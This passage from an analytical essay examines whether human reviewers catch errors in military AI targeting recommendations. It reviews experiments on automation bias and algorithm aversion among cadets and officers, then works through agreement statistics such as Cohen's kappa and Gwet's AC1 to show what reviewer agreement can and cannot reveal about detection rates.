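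Warning reviewers about automation bias can have a similar effect. The reviewer in the earlier example approved 855 correct and 40 wrong recommendations out of 1,000. If a warning makes the reviewer more sceptical, so that they reject a random fifth of these, the approved list falls to 684 correct and 32 wrong recommendations. The detection rate rises from 60% to 68%, which might look like successful training. But the false-rejection rate also rises, from 5% to 24%, and about 4.5% of the approved recommendations are still wrong.

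Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. (The levels are less certain than the contrast. The paper's text puts overall switching at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' sensitivity as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory, where testing gives some indication of reliability. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomised right and wrong advice under both descriptions, so distrusting the less-tested adviser could not help a cadet identify which of its recommendations were wrong. The result shows that cadets pay attention to information about testing, which is useful, but it does not show that they can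 spot an error in a particular recommendation.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), the largest military study, reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Contrary to what many legal scholars had expected, the abstract, as reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

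The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlined in advance an experiment in which participants would assess target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reported that personnel were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information removed the gap. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, described this information as three points of source data accompanying the strike scenario.

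Shereshevsky also rightly complains that writers on military AI have repeated the claim of automation bias until it sounds like established fact, mostly without testing it on anyone. With more than 2,000 military participants and a realistic interface, this study provides the strongest evidence so far that personnel do not automatically defer to a targeting system because it is a machine. However, Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

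Yet the difference in approval rates between human and AI sources is a limited measure of whether review works. Suppose half of the targets from each source are wrong, and personnel approve 80% of those from human analysts and 70% of those from the AI. They would be averse to the AI relative to human analysts, but would still approve at least 20 wrong targets in every 100 from the AI, even if they approved every correct one. Personnel can therefore trust the AI less than human analysts and still trust both too much. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report willingness to approve, but not how often personnel detected wrong targets.

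The finding about explanations has the same ambiguity. The researchers say that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This would be an improvement if they helped personnel approve correct targets while still rejecting wrong ones. But an explanation can also make a wrong target look better supported. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which some kinds of explanation made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little AI background. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to attach explanations to both correct and wrong targets and report approvals for each.

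These results could be consistent with the testimony about 20-second Lavender reviews if people behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them, a possibility one of Schneier's readers raised. Another possibility is that the organisation had already decided how much staff should trust Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong about hasty individual decisions, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They also point out that if procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are not really an individual's automation bias. An experiment that leaves each participant free to decide would miss errors caused by such procedures.

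### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Officer cadets in Australia seemed neither to defer to AI nor to resist it. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) put cadets in the role of a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away. They had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips in which a stranger approached, holding a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip finish.

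Some clips carried text labels that imitated the output of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen. The labels could be right, wrong or absent. The first 54 cadets showed no sign of using them. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it and recruited another 27 cadets. The task became harder, with correct decisions falling from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels had no statistically significant effect in either series.

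This is weak evidence that labels have no effect. Each of the 27 cadets saw six blurred clips from each series, which makes 162 decisions per series and only about 54 for each type of label. In the blurred rifle-and-camera series, the researchers' model predicted a right decision 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but even that difference was not statistically significant. It is probably noise, since wrong labels should hardly improve decisions. But a study that cannot distinguish a 17-point gap from chance could easily miss a smaller effect that would matter in combat.

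The cadets were not always right to trust their own eyes. In the clear footage, their estimated chance of making the right decision was 94% when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% when the object was a camera, meaning that they shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, yet the estimated difference between correct and incorrect labels across the series was zero. The statistical model estimated one label effect for rifles and cameras together, so a benefit limited to the camera clips might not show up.

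In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer some reasons for the null result. The briefing told cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. People may also prefer direct perception to information from an unfamiliar tool, even one they believe is accurate. Dobos and colleagues observe that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

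Inattention to the AI helps human review only while the reviewer's own judgment is good. It is also more plausible for a gunner watching a person approach than for a target analyst, because the gunner can look at the person as well as the AI's label. An analyst who must decide whether a phone belongs to an enemy unit may have nothing to observe directly.

### What senior officers say they trust

The cadet studies leave out the people who set the rules for using AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated profiles of nine hypothetical AI systems in a large war against a peer adversary. The profiles varied at random in nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties and regulation, which let Lushenko estimate the separate effect of each feature.

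On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. Civilian harm had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest casualty level. International or American regulation raised trust, while the type of platform made no clear difference.

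Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. They do show that senior officers trust AI only under certain conditions. But the survey gave officers each system's precision and the number of civilians it would harm, which a reviewer facing a single recommendation does not know. An officer who sincerely favours human control can still approve a long list of targets without finding the mistakes.

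Lushenko also showed respondents the same scenario before and after the main set, and they gave the same answer 87% of the time. The ratings were therefore fairly reliable, but the system was hypothetical, so there is no actual performance to check their validity against.

### Why the studies point different ways

Differences in the evidence available to participants explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. In the easier aircraft rounds and the Australian clips, people could answer from the evidence on the screen without an adviser, and most stuck with what they saw. The Israeli personnel were judging intelligence that someone else had collected, so its source mattered more, although this effect was weaker when the researchers supplied extra detail.

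Stakes probably account for another part of the difference. West Point cadets, who classified aircraft without any casualty estimate, changed their answers at nearly the same rate for AI advisers (6.5%) and human advisers (6.1%). The Israeli preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike threatened many civilians, as the broader research on algorithm aversion would predict. However, nobody has yet varied the stakes within the West Point task, so this comparison is still between different people doing different tasks.

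The instructions people receive may affect how they respond to AI advice as much as military training does. Describing an adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled the rate at which West Point cadets switched answers, which is about the same as the ratio between the public's overall switching rate and the cadets'. The Australian researchers, by contrast, warned their cadets that labels could be wrong. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same soldiers depending on whether the briefing stresses reliability or error. The briefing a force gives its reviewers before they start using a real system could also affect how they respond to its advice.

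The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which time constraints increased automation bias. The aircraft task allowed no more than 10 seconds, while the Australian study used clips of around 20 seconds. But the aircraft study also used obscured features to make the task difficult, and the Australian study was not designed to test different time limits. A commander therefore cannot use these results to estimate how much automation bias would fall if reviewers had 14 minutes per recommendation instead of 20 seconds.

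Over-reliance and under-reliance are separate rates, and one person can be high on both. A reviewer may accept an AI's plausible mistakes and still reject a correct recommendation that looks strange. Soldiers in the same operations centre could therefore both over-trust and distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing one rate does not automatically reduce the other, which seems right even though their aversion figures need correcting.

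### Conditions the experiments did not reproduce

The aircraft study tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture errors of omission, the other form of automation bias, because participants in the no-advice condition had no opportunity to revise their answers. In targeting, the software might fail to flag a clinic, and a reviewer used to seeing warnings about protected sites might take the lack of a warning as proof that no clinic is there. The Australian clips without labels come closer to testing this kind of error, but the cadets had no reason to read a missing label as an all-clear.

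The experiments also did not test the effects of fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, including a questionnaire, so neither shows how people review entries eight hours into a night shift with forty still waiting. The participants' answers also had no serious consequences. West Point students earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey, and Australian cadets shot role players on video. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or the stress might make them perform worse, as it may have done aboard the Vincennes.

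Half of the advice in the aircraft study was wrong, whereas a fielded system might be wrong one time in ten or one time in a hundred. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully, even though it may be wrong. The 8.3% rate for cadets could therefore underestimate the rate for a system that is usually right.

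The errors in these experiments also did not come from a working targeting system. The aircraft experiment assigned wrong advice at random, regardless of how confusing the image was. A real classifier is more likely to fail on a confusing image, such as a bundle of pipes that looks like a rocket launcher, and the same image may fool the analyst. Suppose cadets judge 77% of all images correctly but only 40% of those that the classifier gets wrong. If they still abandon only 10% of their correct answers, they would catch 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of the classifier's errors, about half the 69% estimated from random errors.

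## Measuring agreement between reviewers

A force can check whether its reviewers reach the same verdicts on the same recommendations even when nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Several coefficients measure this agreement, but when reviewers approve nearly everything, two of the most common can conflict, with one indicating strong agreement and the other weak agreement on the same data.

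### How to run an agreement study

Suppose an operations centre wants to test its reviewers on entries like the one for the lorry. It draws a random sample of recommendations and gives each one to at least two reviewers, with the same evidence, instructions and time limit. The reviewers work alone, without seeing each other's verdicts, because a junior analyst who knows what a senior one decided may adopt that verdict. They can discuss their disagreements afterwards, but the study should use the verdicts they gave beforehand.

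Measuring agreement requires reviewers to judge enough of the same cases. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts checked 449 answers from AI systems, but only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers had between 11 and 22 answers in common. The researchers rightly called their agreement analysis exploratory. In target review, rejections may also be rare. If each reviewer rejects 5% of entries, a sample of 100 contains about five rejections per reviewer, too few to tell whether they object to the same things. Adding doubtful-looking entries would produce more rejections but also change the share of approvals. Most agreement coefficients depend on that share, so the result would no longer describe everyday work.

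If all the reviewers see the AI's recommendation first, they may agree because each has deferred to it, so the study no longer measures whether they reach the same judgment independently. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, avoided this by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgments, as in the aircraft experiments. If several analysts judge the lorry the same way before seeing the software's label, the label cannot be the reason they agree.

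Medical studies show how large this effect can be. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% when they had the AI's output. Their accuracy also improved greatly, so much of the new agreement was on correct answers. But readers followed the AI in 70% of cases when it missed an abnormality and in 76% when it raised a false alarm. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Those radiologists had useful knowledge of their own. When at least five of them contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances.

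A rise in agreement does not show whether the AI has corrected reviewers' mistakes or led them to share one. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that video annotators with AI suggestions agreed slightly more than those without (0.67 against 0.62 on a scale for comparing labels). The paper does not treat the increase as a success in itself, because it could reflect either less random variation or anchoring on the model. A force would do best to record reviewers' verdicts both before and after they see the AI's recommendation. The later verdicts show how sign-off normally works, while the earlier ones show what reviewers could contribute without the AI.

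### The coefficients and the data they suit

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither looks at the evidence. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of cases at random will both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all adjust for chance with the same formula,

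(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they define *E*. In the table, *x* and *y* are the shares of entries that the two reviewers approve, and *m* is the share of approvals among all verdicts.

| Measure | Formula for approve-or-reject verdicts | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | *A* = matching verdicts / all cases | Categories, two reviewers |
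| Cohen's kappa | *E* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) | Categories, two reviewers |
| Fleiss' kappa | *E* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² | Categories, the same number of reviewers for every case |
| Gwet's AC1 | *E* = 2*m*(1 − *m*) | Categories, two or more reviewers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement | Categories, ranks or measurements, with gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between cases / total variance | Numerical estimates, two or more reviewers |

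With more than two reviewers, *A* is the share of pairs that agree. If two of three analysts approve an entry and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the entry scores 1/3. With more than two verdicts, such as approve, reject and send back, both kappas sum the chances of a match in each category. For AC1, *E* becomes the sum of *m*(1 − *m*) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

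Krippendorff's alpha is useful when some analysts were off shift and missed part of the sample, since it needs only two verdicts on a case. It also lets researchers weight disagreements by how serious they are, for example by counting "approve" against "send back" as half as serious as "approve" against "reject". The formula divides the average disagreement within cases by the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole study.

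The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical estimates, such as how many civilians are near the lorry. Suppose 60% of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between sites, 20% from some analysts always guessing higher than others, and 20% from noise. The correlation is then 0.60. If only the ranking of sites matters, the constant differences between analysts can be ignored, and the correlation becomes 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. If staff use the average of three analysts' estimates, it is about 0.82, because averaging cuts both kinds of unwanted variance to a third. The figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which version was used. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise researchers to settle four questions first: whether the same people rate every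 case, whether they represent a larger group, whether one rating or an average matters, and whether raters must match exactly or only rank cases alike.

### The same 94% agreement at different approval rates

Two reviewers judge 1,000 recommendations with these results:

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A approves | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 30 | 20 | 50 |
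| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 940 entries, or 94%. For Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. Fleiss' kappa is the same here because both reviewers approve the same share, and Krippendorff's alpha differs only in the fourth decimal place. For AC1, the chance term is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

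If the same reviewers had approved half the entries and still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would be 0.5 under both formulas, and both coefficients would be 0.88. The next table holds agreement at 94% and varies only the approval rate. Its last column shows how often one reviewer rejects an entry that the other rejected.

| Each reviewer approves | Both approve | Both reject | Kappa | AC1 | Rejections the other reviewer shares |
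|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 470 | 470 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 80% | 770 | 170 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 85% |
| 90% | 870 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 70% |
| 95% | 920 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
| 97% | 940 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.94 | 0% |

The low values of kappa in the bottom rows are useful for target review, although many researchers treat them as a defect of the statistic and call them the "kappa paradox". A commander who relies on reviewers to stop bad recommendations needs to know when the reviewers don't object to the same ones. In the last row, the two reviewers agree 94% of the time and AC1 is at its highest, but they never objected to the same entry.

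The case for AC1 is still serious. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed the coefficient, argues that the chance term in Cohen's kappa makes sense only if the two sets of verdicts are independent. Reviewers who carefully examine the same evidence will not give independent verdicts. If nearly all the recommendations are correct and both reviewers check every one, most of their joint approvals are genuine agreement, but kappa counts most of that agreement as chance.

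But AC1 has the opposite fault. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it can be positive even when reviewers decide independently at random. The two reviewers who approve a random 95% of entries have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. The 0.93 in the worked example is only about 0.03 higher, which makes it much less impressive.

The choice between the two coefficients depends partly on what a joint approval means. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who inspect aircraft with a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and a box that both engineers leave empty is real agreement if both looked for the defect. Two approvals of the lorry entry are likewise real agreement if both analysts watched the video. Neither coefficient can show whether they did. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing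 the results and reporting agreement on each verdict separately. In the worked example, agreement is 97% for approvals and 40% for rejections.

Kappa is also a poor way to track reviewers over time because it depends on base rates. The two reviewers from the start each catch 60% of wrong recommendations, wrongly reject 5% of correct ones and make their mistakes independently. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, their kappa is 0.29 and their AC1 is 0.84. If better software cuts that share to 1% and the reviewers are exactly as good as before, kappa falls to 0.06 and AC1 rises to 0.89.

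### Reviewers who approve everything

If both reviewers approve all 1,000 recommendations, observed agreement and Cohen's chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. The chance term for AC1 is zero, so AC1 is 1, its highest possible value. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluating AI answers, mentions this difference and marks such cases in its tables. A summary that gave only AC1 would show a perfect score even if neither reviewer had opened an entry.

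If only one of two reviewers approves everything, kappa is zero however good the other is. Suppose reviewer A approves all 1,000 entries, and reviewer B correctly rejects the 50 that are wrong and approves the rest. They agree on 95%, chance agreement is also 95%, and kappa is 0. Kappa was also 0.000 in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public comments about AI harms, because one of two annotators always chose the dominant category. An inspector who sees a kappa of zero should therefore check each reviewer's rejection rate before concluding that both are guessing.

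### Scientists who judged reviews of research papers

Highly qualified experts diverge in the same way. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism's main point was correct. If it was, they also rated the criticism's significance and, unless they considered it trivial, its evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms, so 908 criticisms received two verdicts on correctness.

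The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 84.7% of the 568 human-written criticisms. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81. The last column below is an estimate from the published coefficients, assuming that first and second scientists found about the same share of criticisms incorrect.

| Criticisms written by | Number | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Incorrect" verdicts the other scientist shared |
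|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | about 20% |
| AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | about 54% |
| All | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | about 36% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to the paradox and use AC1 as their main measure. That is reasonable for measuring how often two scientists give the same answer. However, AC1 is almost the same for human and AI criticisms, whereas kappa reflects what looks like a large difference in how often scientists agree that a criticism is incorrect. When one scientist called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed about half the time, compared with about one time in five for human criticisms.

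The AC1 of 0.81 is also close to what random verdicts would produce. The published figures imply that the scientists judged about 90.4% of the human criticisms correct. Two people who each marked that share of criticisms correct at random would agree on about 83% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.79.

The scientists had no training or calibration session and were told to mark a criticism incorrect if they had "any slight doubt", so they may have applied different thresholds without being careless. The estimate for human criticisms is also based on only about 11 that both scientists rejected. But military reviewers may also have to decide how much doubt justifies a rejection, and they may have less time than these scientists, who spent about three hours or more on each paper.

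Agreement can also be weak when experts check AI-produced work and reject a good deal of it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training checked 40 data analyses by AI agents for major errors, with three reviewers per analysis. On average, they passed 69% of the analyses. The AC1 between pairs of reviewers was 0.30, which corresponds to about 60% agreement. Reviewers who passed 69% at random would agree about 57% of the time.

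### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many studies describe coefficients in words, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, as given in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a kappa of zero or less is "poor", above zero to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide.

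On this scale, the two reviewers in the worked example have "fair" agreement according to kappa and "almost perfect" agreement according to AC1. Kim and colleagues print such labels beside both coefficients, so agreement between the scientists' verdicts on human criticisms is labelled both "slight" and "almost perfect" in the same row. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

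The Landis and Koch labels would not be a safety threshold even if everyone used the same coefficient. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* warns that agreement considered good in psychology may be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work, and Geijer and colleagues add that no coefficient translates directly into clinical usefulness. The pair who each miss 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations have an AC1 of 0.84 and would receive the top label. A safety threshold needs to specify how many wrong recommendations may get through and how many correct ones the force can tolerate losing, and the Landis and Koch scale specifies neither.

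### Confidence intervals and repeated cases

An agreement coefficient from a sample also needs a confidence interval to show how much it might change with a different sample of cases. In the worked example, the usual large-sample formula gives kappa a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.49. With 100 recommendations in the same proportions, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.77, which runs from "poor" to "substantial". It would be this wide because both reviewers would reject only two of the 100 recommendations, and one more or one fewer joint rejection would change kappa considerably.

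Agreement among more than two reviewers can be measured with Fleiss' kappa. Gwet showed in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula researchers customarily use for this coefficient is not valid for confidence intervals, although popular software includes it. Geijer and colleagues suggest the bootstrap instead. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient each time. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If many cases come from one drone flight, the computer should draw whole flights, since cases from the same flight are likely to succeed or fail together.

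Such an interval usually accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of cases. If the study used two of the centre's forty analysts, a narrow interval is little evidence of how closely the other thirty-eight would agree.

Researchers can also test whether reviewers agree with themselves by showing each person some of the same entries again after a few weeks, mixed with new ones so that the repeats are hard to recognise. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists who scored scans twice were almost as consistent without AI assistance (kappa 0.573) as with it (kappa 0.584).

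These tests help explain disagreement between reviewers. If two analysts contradict each other but each gives consistent verdicts over time, they probably apply different standards or notice different things. If each analyst's verdicts also change from one month to the next, at least part of the disagreement is noise.

Neither self-consistency nor agreement with a colleague measures accuracy. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent judge the urgency of 100 home medical readings five times each. It gave the same answer all five times for 83 of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 (bootstrap interval 0.79 to 0.91). Measuring the agent's accuracy required a separate study on other readings, with the majority verdict of human clinicians as the reference. Against that reference, the agent detected 23 of 24 emergencies (95.8%). In a separate analysis comparing it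 with individual clinicians, the agent detected 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians 60.0%. Comparison with a majority verdict still could not reveal an error that most of the clinicians shared.

### From agreement to the detection rate

The 1,000 verdict pairs in the worked example are compatible with almost any detection rate:

| Which recommendations were wrong | Each reviewer's detection rate | Each reviewer's false-rejection rate |
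|---|---:|---:|
| The 20 that both rejected | 100% | 3.1% |
| Those 20 and 80 that both approved | 20% | 3.3% |
| 100 that both approved | 0% | 5.6% |

Agreement is 94%, kappa 0.37 and AC1 0.93 in every row. High agreement is therefore not evidence of a high detection rate unless there is another reason to think the reviewers were examining the right things. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, note that people with the same limitations can agree consistently and still be wrong, as two analysts with the same outdated list of protected sites would be. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may inflate agreement. If two analysts take 20 seconds per entry and agree almost every time, their speed may explain the agreement.

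Knowing that the reviewers make their mistakes independently would help, but it would not be enough to determine their detection rate. If their mistakes are independent and both reviewers have the same detection and false-rejection rates, the results of the worked example imply a detection rate of about 98% when 2% of the recommendations are wrong, 63% when 5% are wrong, and 45% when 10% are wrong. Two reviewers' verdicts cannot show which of these is true, though statistical models that use more reviewers attempt to estimate it.

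An outside estimate of the software's error rate allows firmer conclusions. If an audit finds that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, each reviewer caught at most 50, because each rejected only 50. Together they rejected 80 different recommendations, so at least 20 wrong ones got past both. If the audit finds that only 40 were wrong, the reviewers' detection rates average at most 75%, because both could have caught the 20 recommendations they both rejected, but only one could have caught each of the other 20 wrong ones.

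Low agreement proves that some verdicts are wrong, but not that wrong recommendations are being approved. The reviewers disagreed on 60 entries, so at least 60 of their 2,000 verdicts were wrong. All 60 could be rejections of correct recommendations by reviewers who also rejected every wrong one, as in the first row of the table. A pair with low agreement can even be a useful safeguard. The pair with a kappa of only 0.29 stops 84 of 100 wrong recommendations when either reviewer can block an entry.

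Disagreement is a bigger problem among the experts who decide what counts as wrong. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged how AI models responded to people in crisis. Their labels for individual conversation turns were too unreliable to use, so the researchers reported that models scored lower in longer conversations but did not try to explain why. A military study would face the same problem if senior analysts could not agree on whether the evidence justified calling the lorry a launcher. Researchers could still count how often reviewers rejected such entries, but they could not calculate a detection rate without an agreed set of wrong recommendations.

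## Disagreement that follows a pattern

Two analysts may disagree about the lorry because one is tired, which is random inconsistency, or because one always wants stronger evidence before approving a strike, which is systematic disagreement.

Extra reviewers help with random slips, because one person's slip tends to cancel another's. When reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, adding more of them does not settle which standard is right, and a majority vote may only show which standard more reviewers on that shift follow.

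### Looking for a pattern before fitting a model

A difference in approval rates is the easiest pattern to check. Suppose analysts A and C judge the same 200 entries, and A approves 184 while C approves 148. Of the 44 entries they disagree on, A alone approved 40 and C alone approved 4. If they shared a standard and made mistakes equally often, each would have approved about half of the 44. The 40 to 4 split means that C almost certainly applies a stricter standard or notices something that A misses.

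Analysts with equal approval rates can still apply different standards, so it also helps to compare the rejections of every pair. In this example, four analysts each reject 40 of 200 entries. The table shows how many rejections each pair shares.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| B | | 8 | 8 |
| C | | | 32 |

Two analysts who each rejected 40 of the 200 entries at random would share about 40 × 40/200 = 8 rejections. A and B therefore object to mostly the same entries, as do C and D, but the two pairs overlap no more than they would by chance. If all four analysts applied the same standard and differed only through random slips, all six numbers would be about the same. Reading the rejected entries might explain the pattern. Perhaps A and B reject weak identifications, while C and D reject strikes near homes. With forty analysts, the table becomes too large to read by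 eye, which is one reason to group reviewers with a statistical model.

Numerical ratings allow a finer breakdown. If analysts score from 0 to 100 how strongly they support a strike, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + case + reviewer + reviewer-by-case + noise.

The case part makes an entry score higher or lower with everybody. The reviewer part is one analyst's habit of scoring above or below colleagues across the board. The reviewer-by-case part is an analyst's particular reaction to a particular entry, and noise is whatever changes when the same analyst scores the same entry again. Here two analysts score two entries twice:

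| | Lorry on an empty road | Lorry beside a clinic | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyst A | 80, 78 | 40, 42 | 60 |
| Analyst B | 50, 52 | 70, 68 | 60 |

Both analysts average 60, so neither is stricter overall. The road entry averages 65 and the clinic entry 55. A scores the road entry 14 points above its average and the clinic entry 14 points below, and B does the reverse. The repeat scores differ by only two points, so nearly all the disagreement is reviewer-by-case, meaning that it depends on which analyst is scoring which entry. Without the second scoring, nobody could distinguish the 14-point deviations from noise.

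More elaborate models estimate these parts together. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) use separate terms for a rater's severity, consistency and bias towards a particular subject. They also let a rating depend on the previous case, and let a rater's ability to tell cases apart change during a session, as it might on a night shift. But they warn that a panel of about five raters makes it difficult to draw conclusions about raters in general.

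A force should also check whether disagreement is more common in the gravest cases, such as entries near hospitals. Reviewers would disagree somewhat more on these cases even if they applied the same standards, because they approve them less automatically. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of entries at random would disagree on 9.5% of them, but at 60% approval they would disagree on 48%. The force should therefore compare the observed disagreement with what the approval rates would produce by chance.

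### How many civilian deaths are too many

The closest military evidence concerns proportionality, the rule of international law that forbids an attack if planners should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply this rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier report in Hebrew, describes the same experiment and includes the full scenarios.

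In both scenarios, country B has invaded country A without justification, and two weeks of fighting have killed soldiers and civilians on both sides. In one scenario, country A can strike B's main headquarters, which would considerably weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three, and the benefit is tactical. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, and the opportunity to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. Participants also learned that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

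Those who accepted the target as legitimate could permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it for almost any number of civilian deaths, or name the highest acceptable number. They could also decline to give a reasoned answer. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes, while laypeople were spread fairly evenly across the three answers. Statman and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts understood the principle in the abstract.

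The numbers varied widely. The table covers only participants who named one.

| Target and group | Participants | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Headquarters, academics | 66 | 50 | 125 | 500 |
| Headquarters, officers | 99 | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Headquarters, laypeople | 196 | 10 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Air base, academics | 69 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Air base, officers | 99 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
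| Air base, laypeople | 160 | 12 | 40 | 100 |

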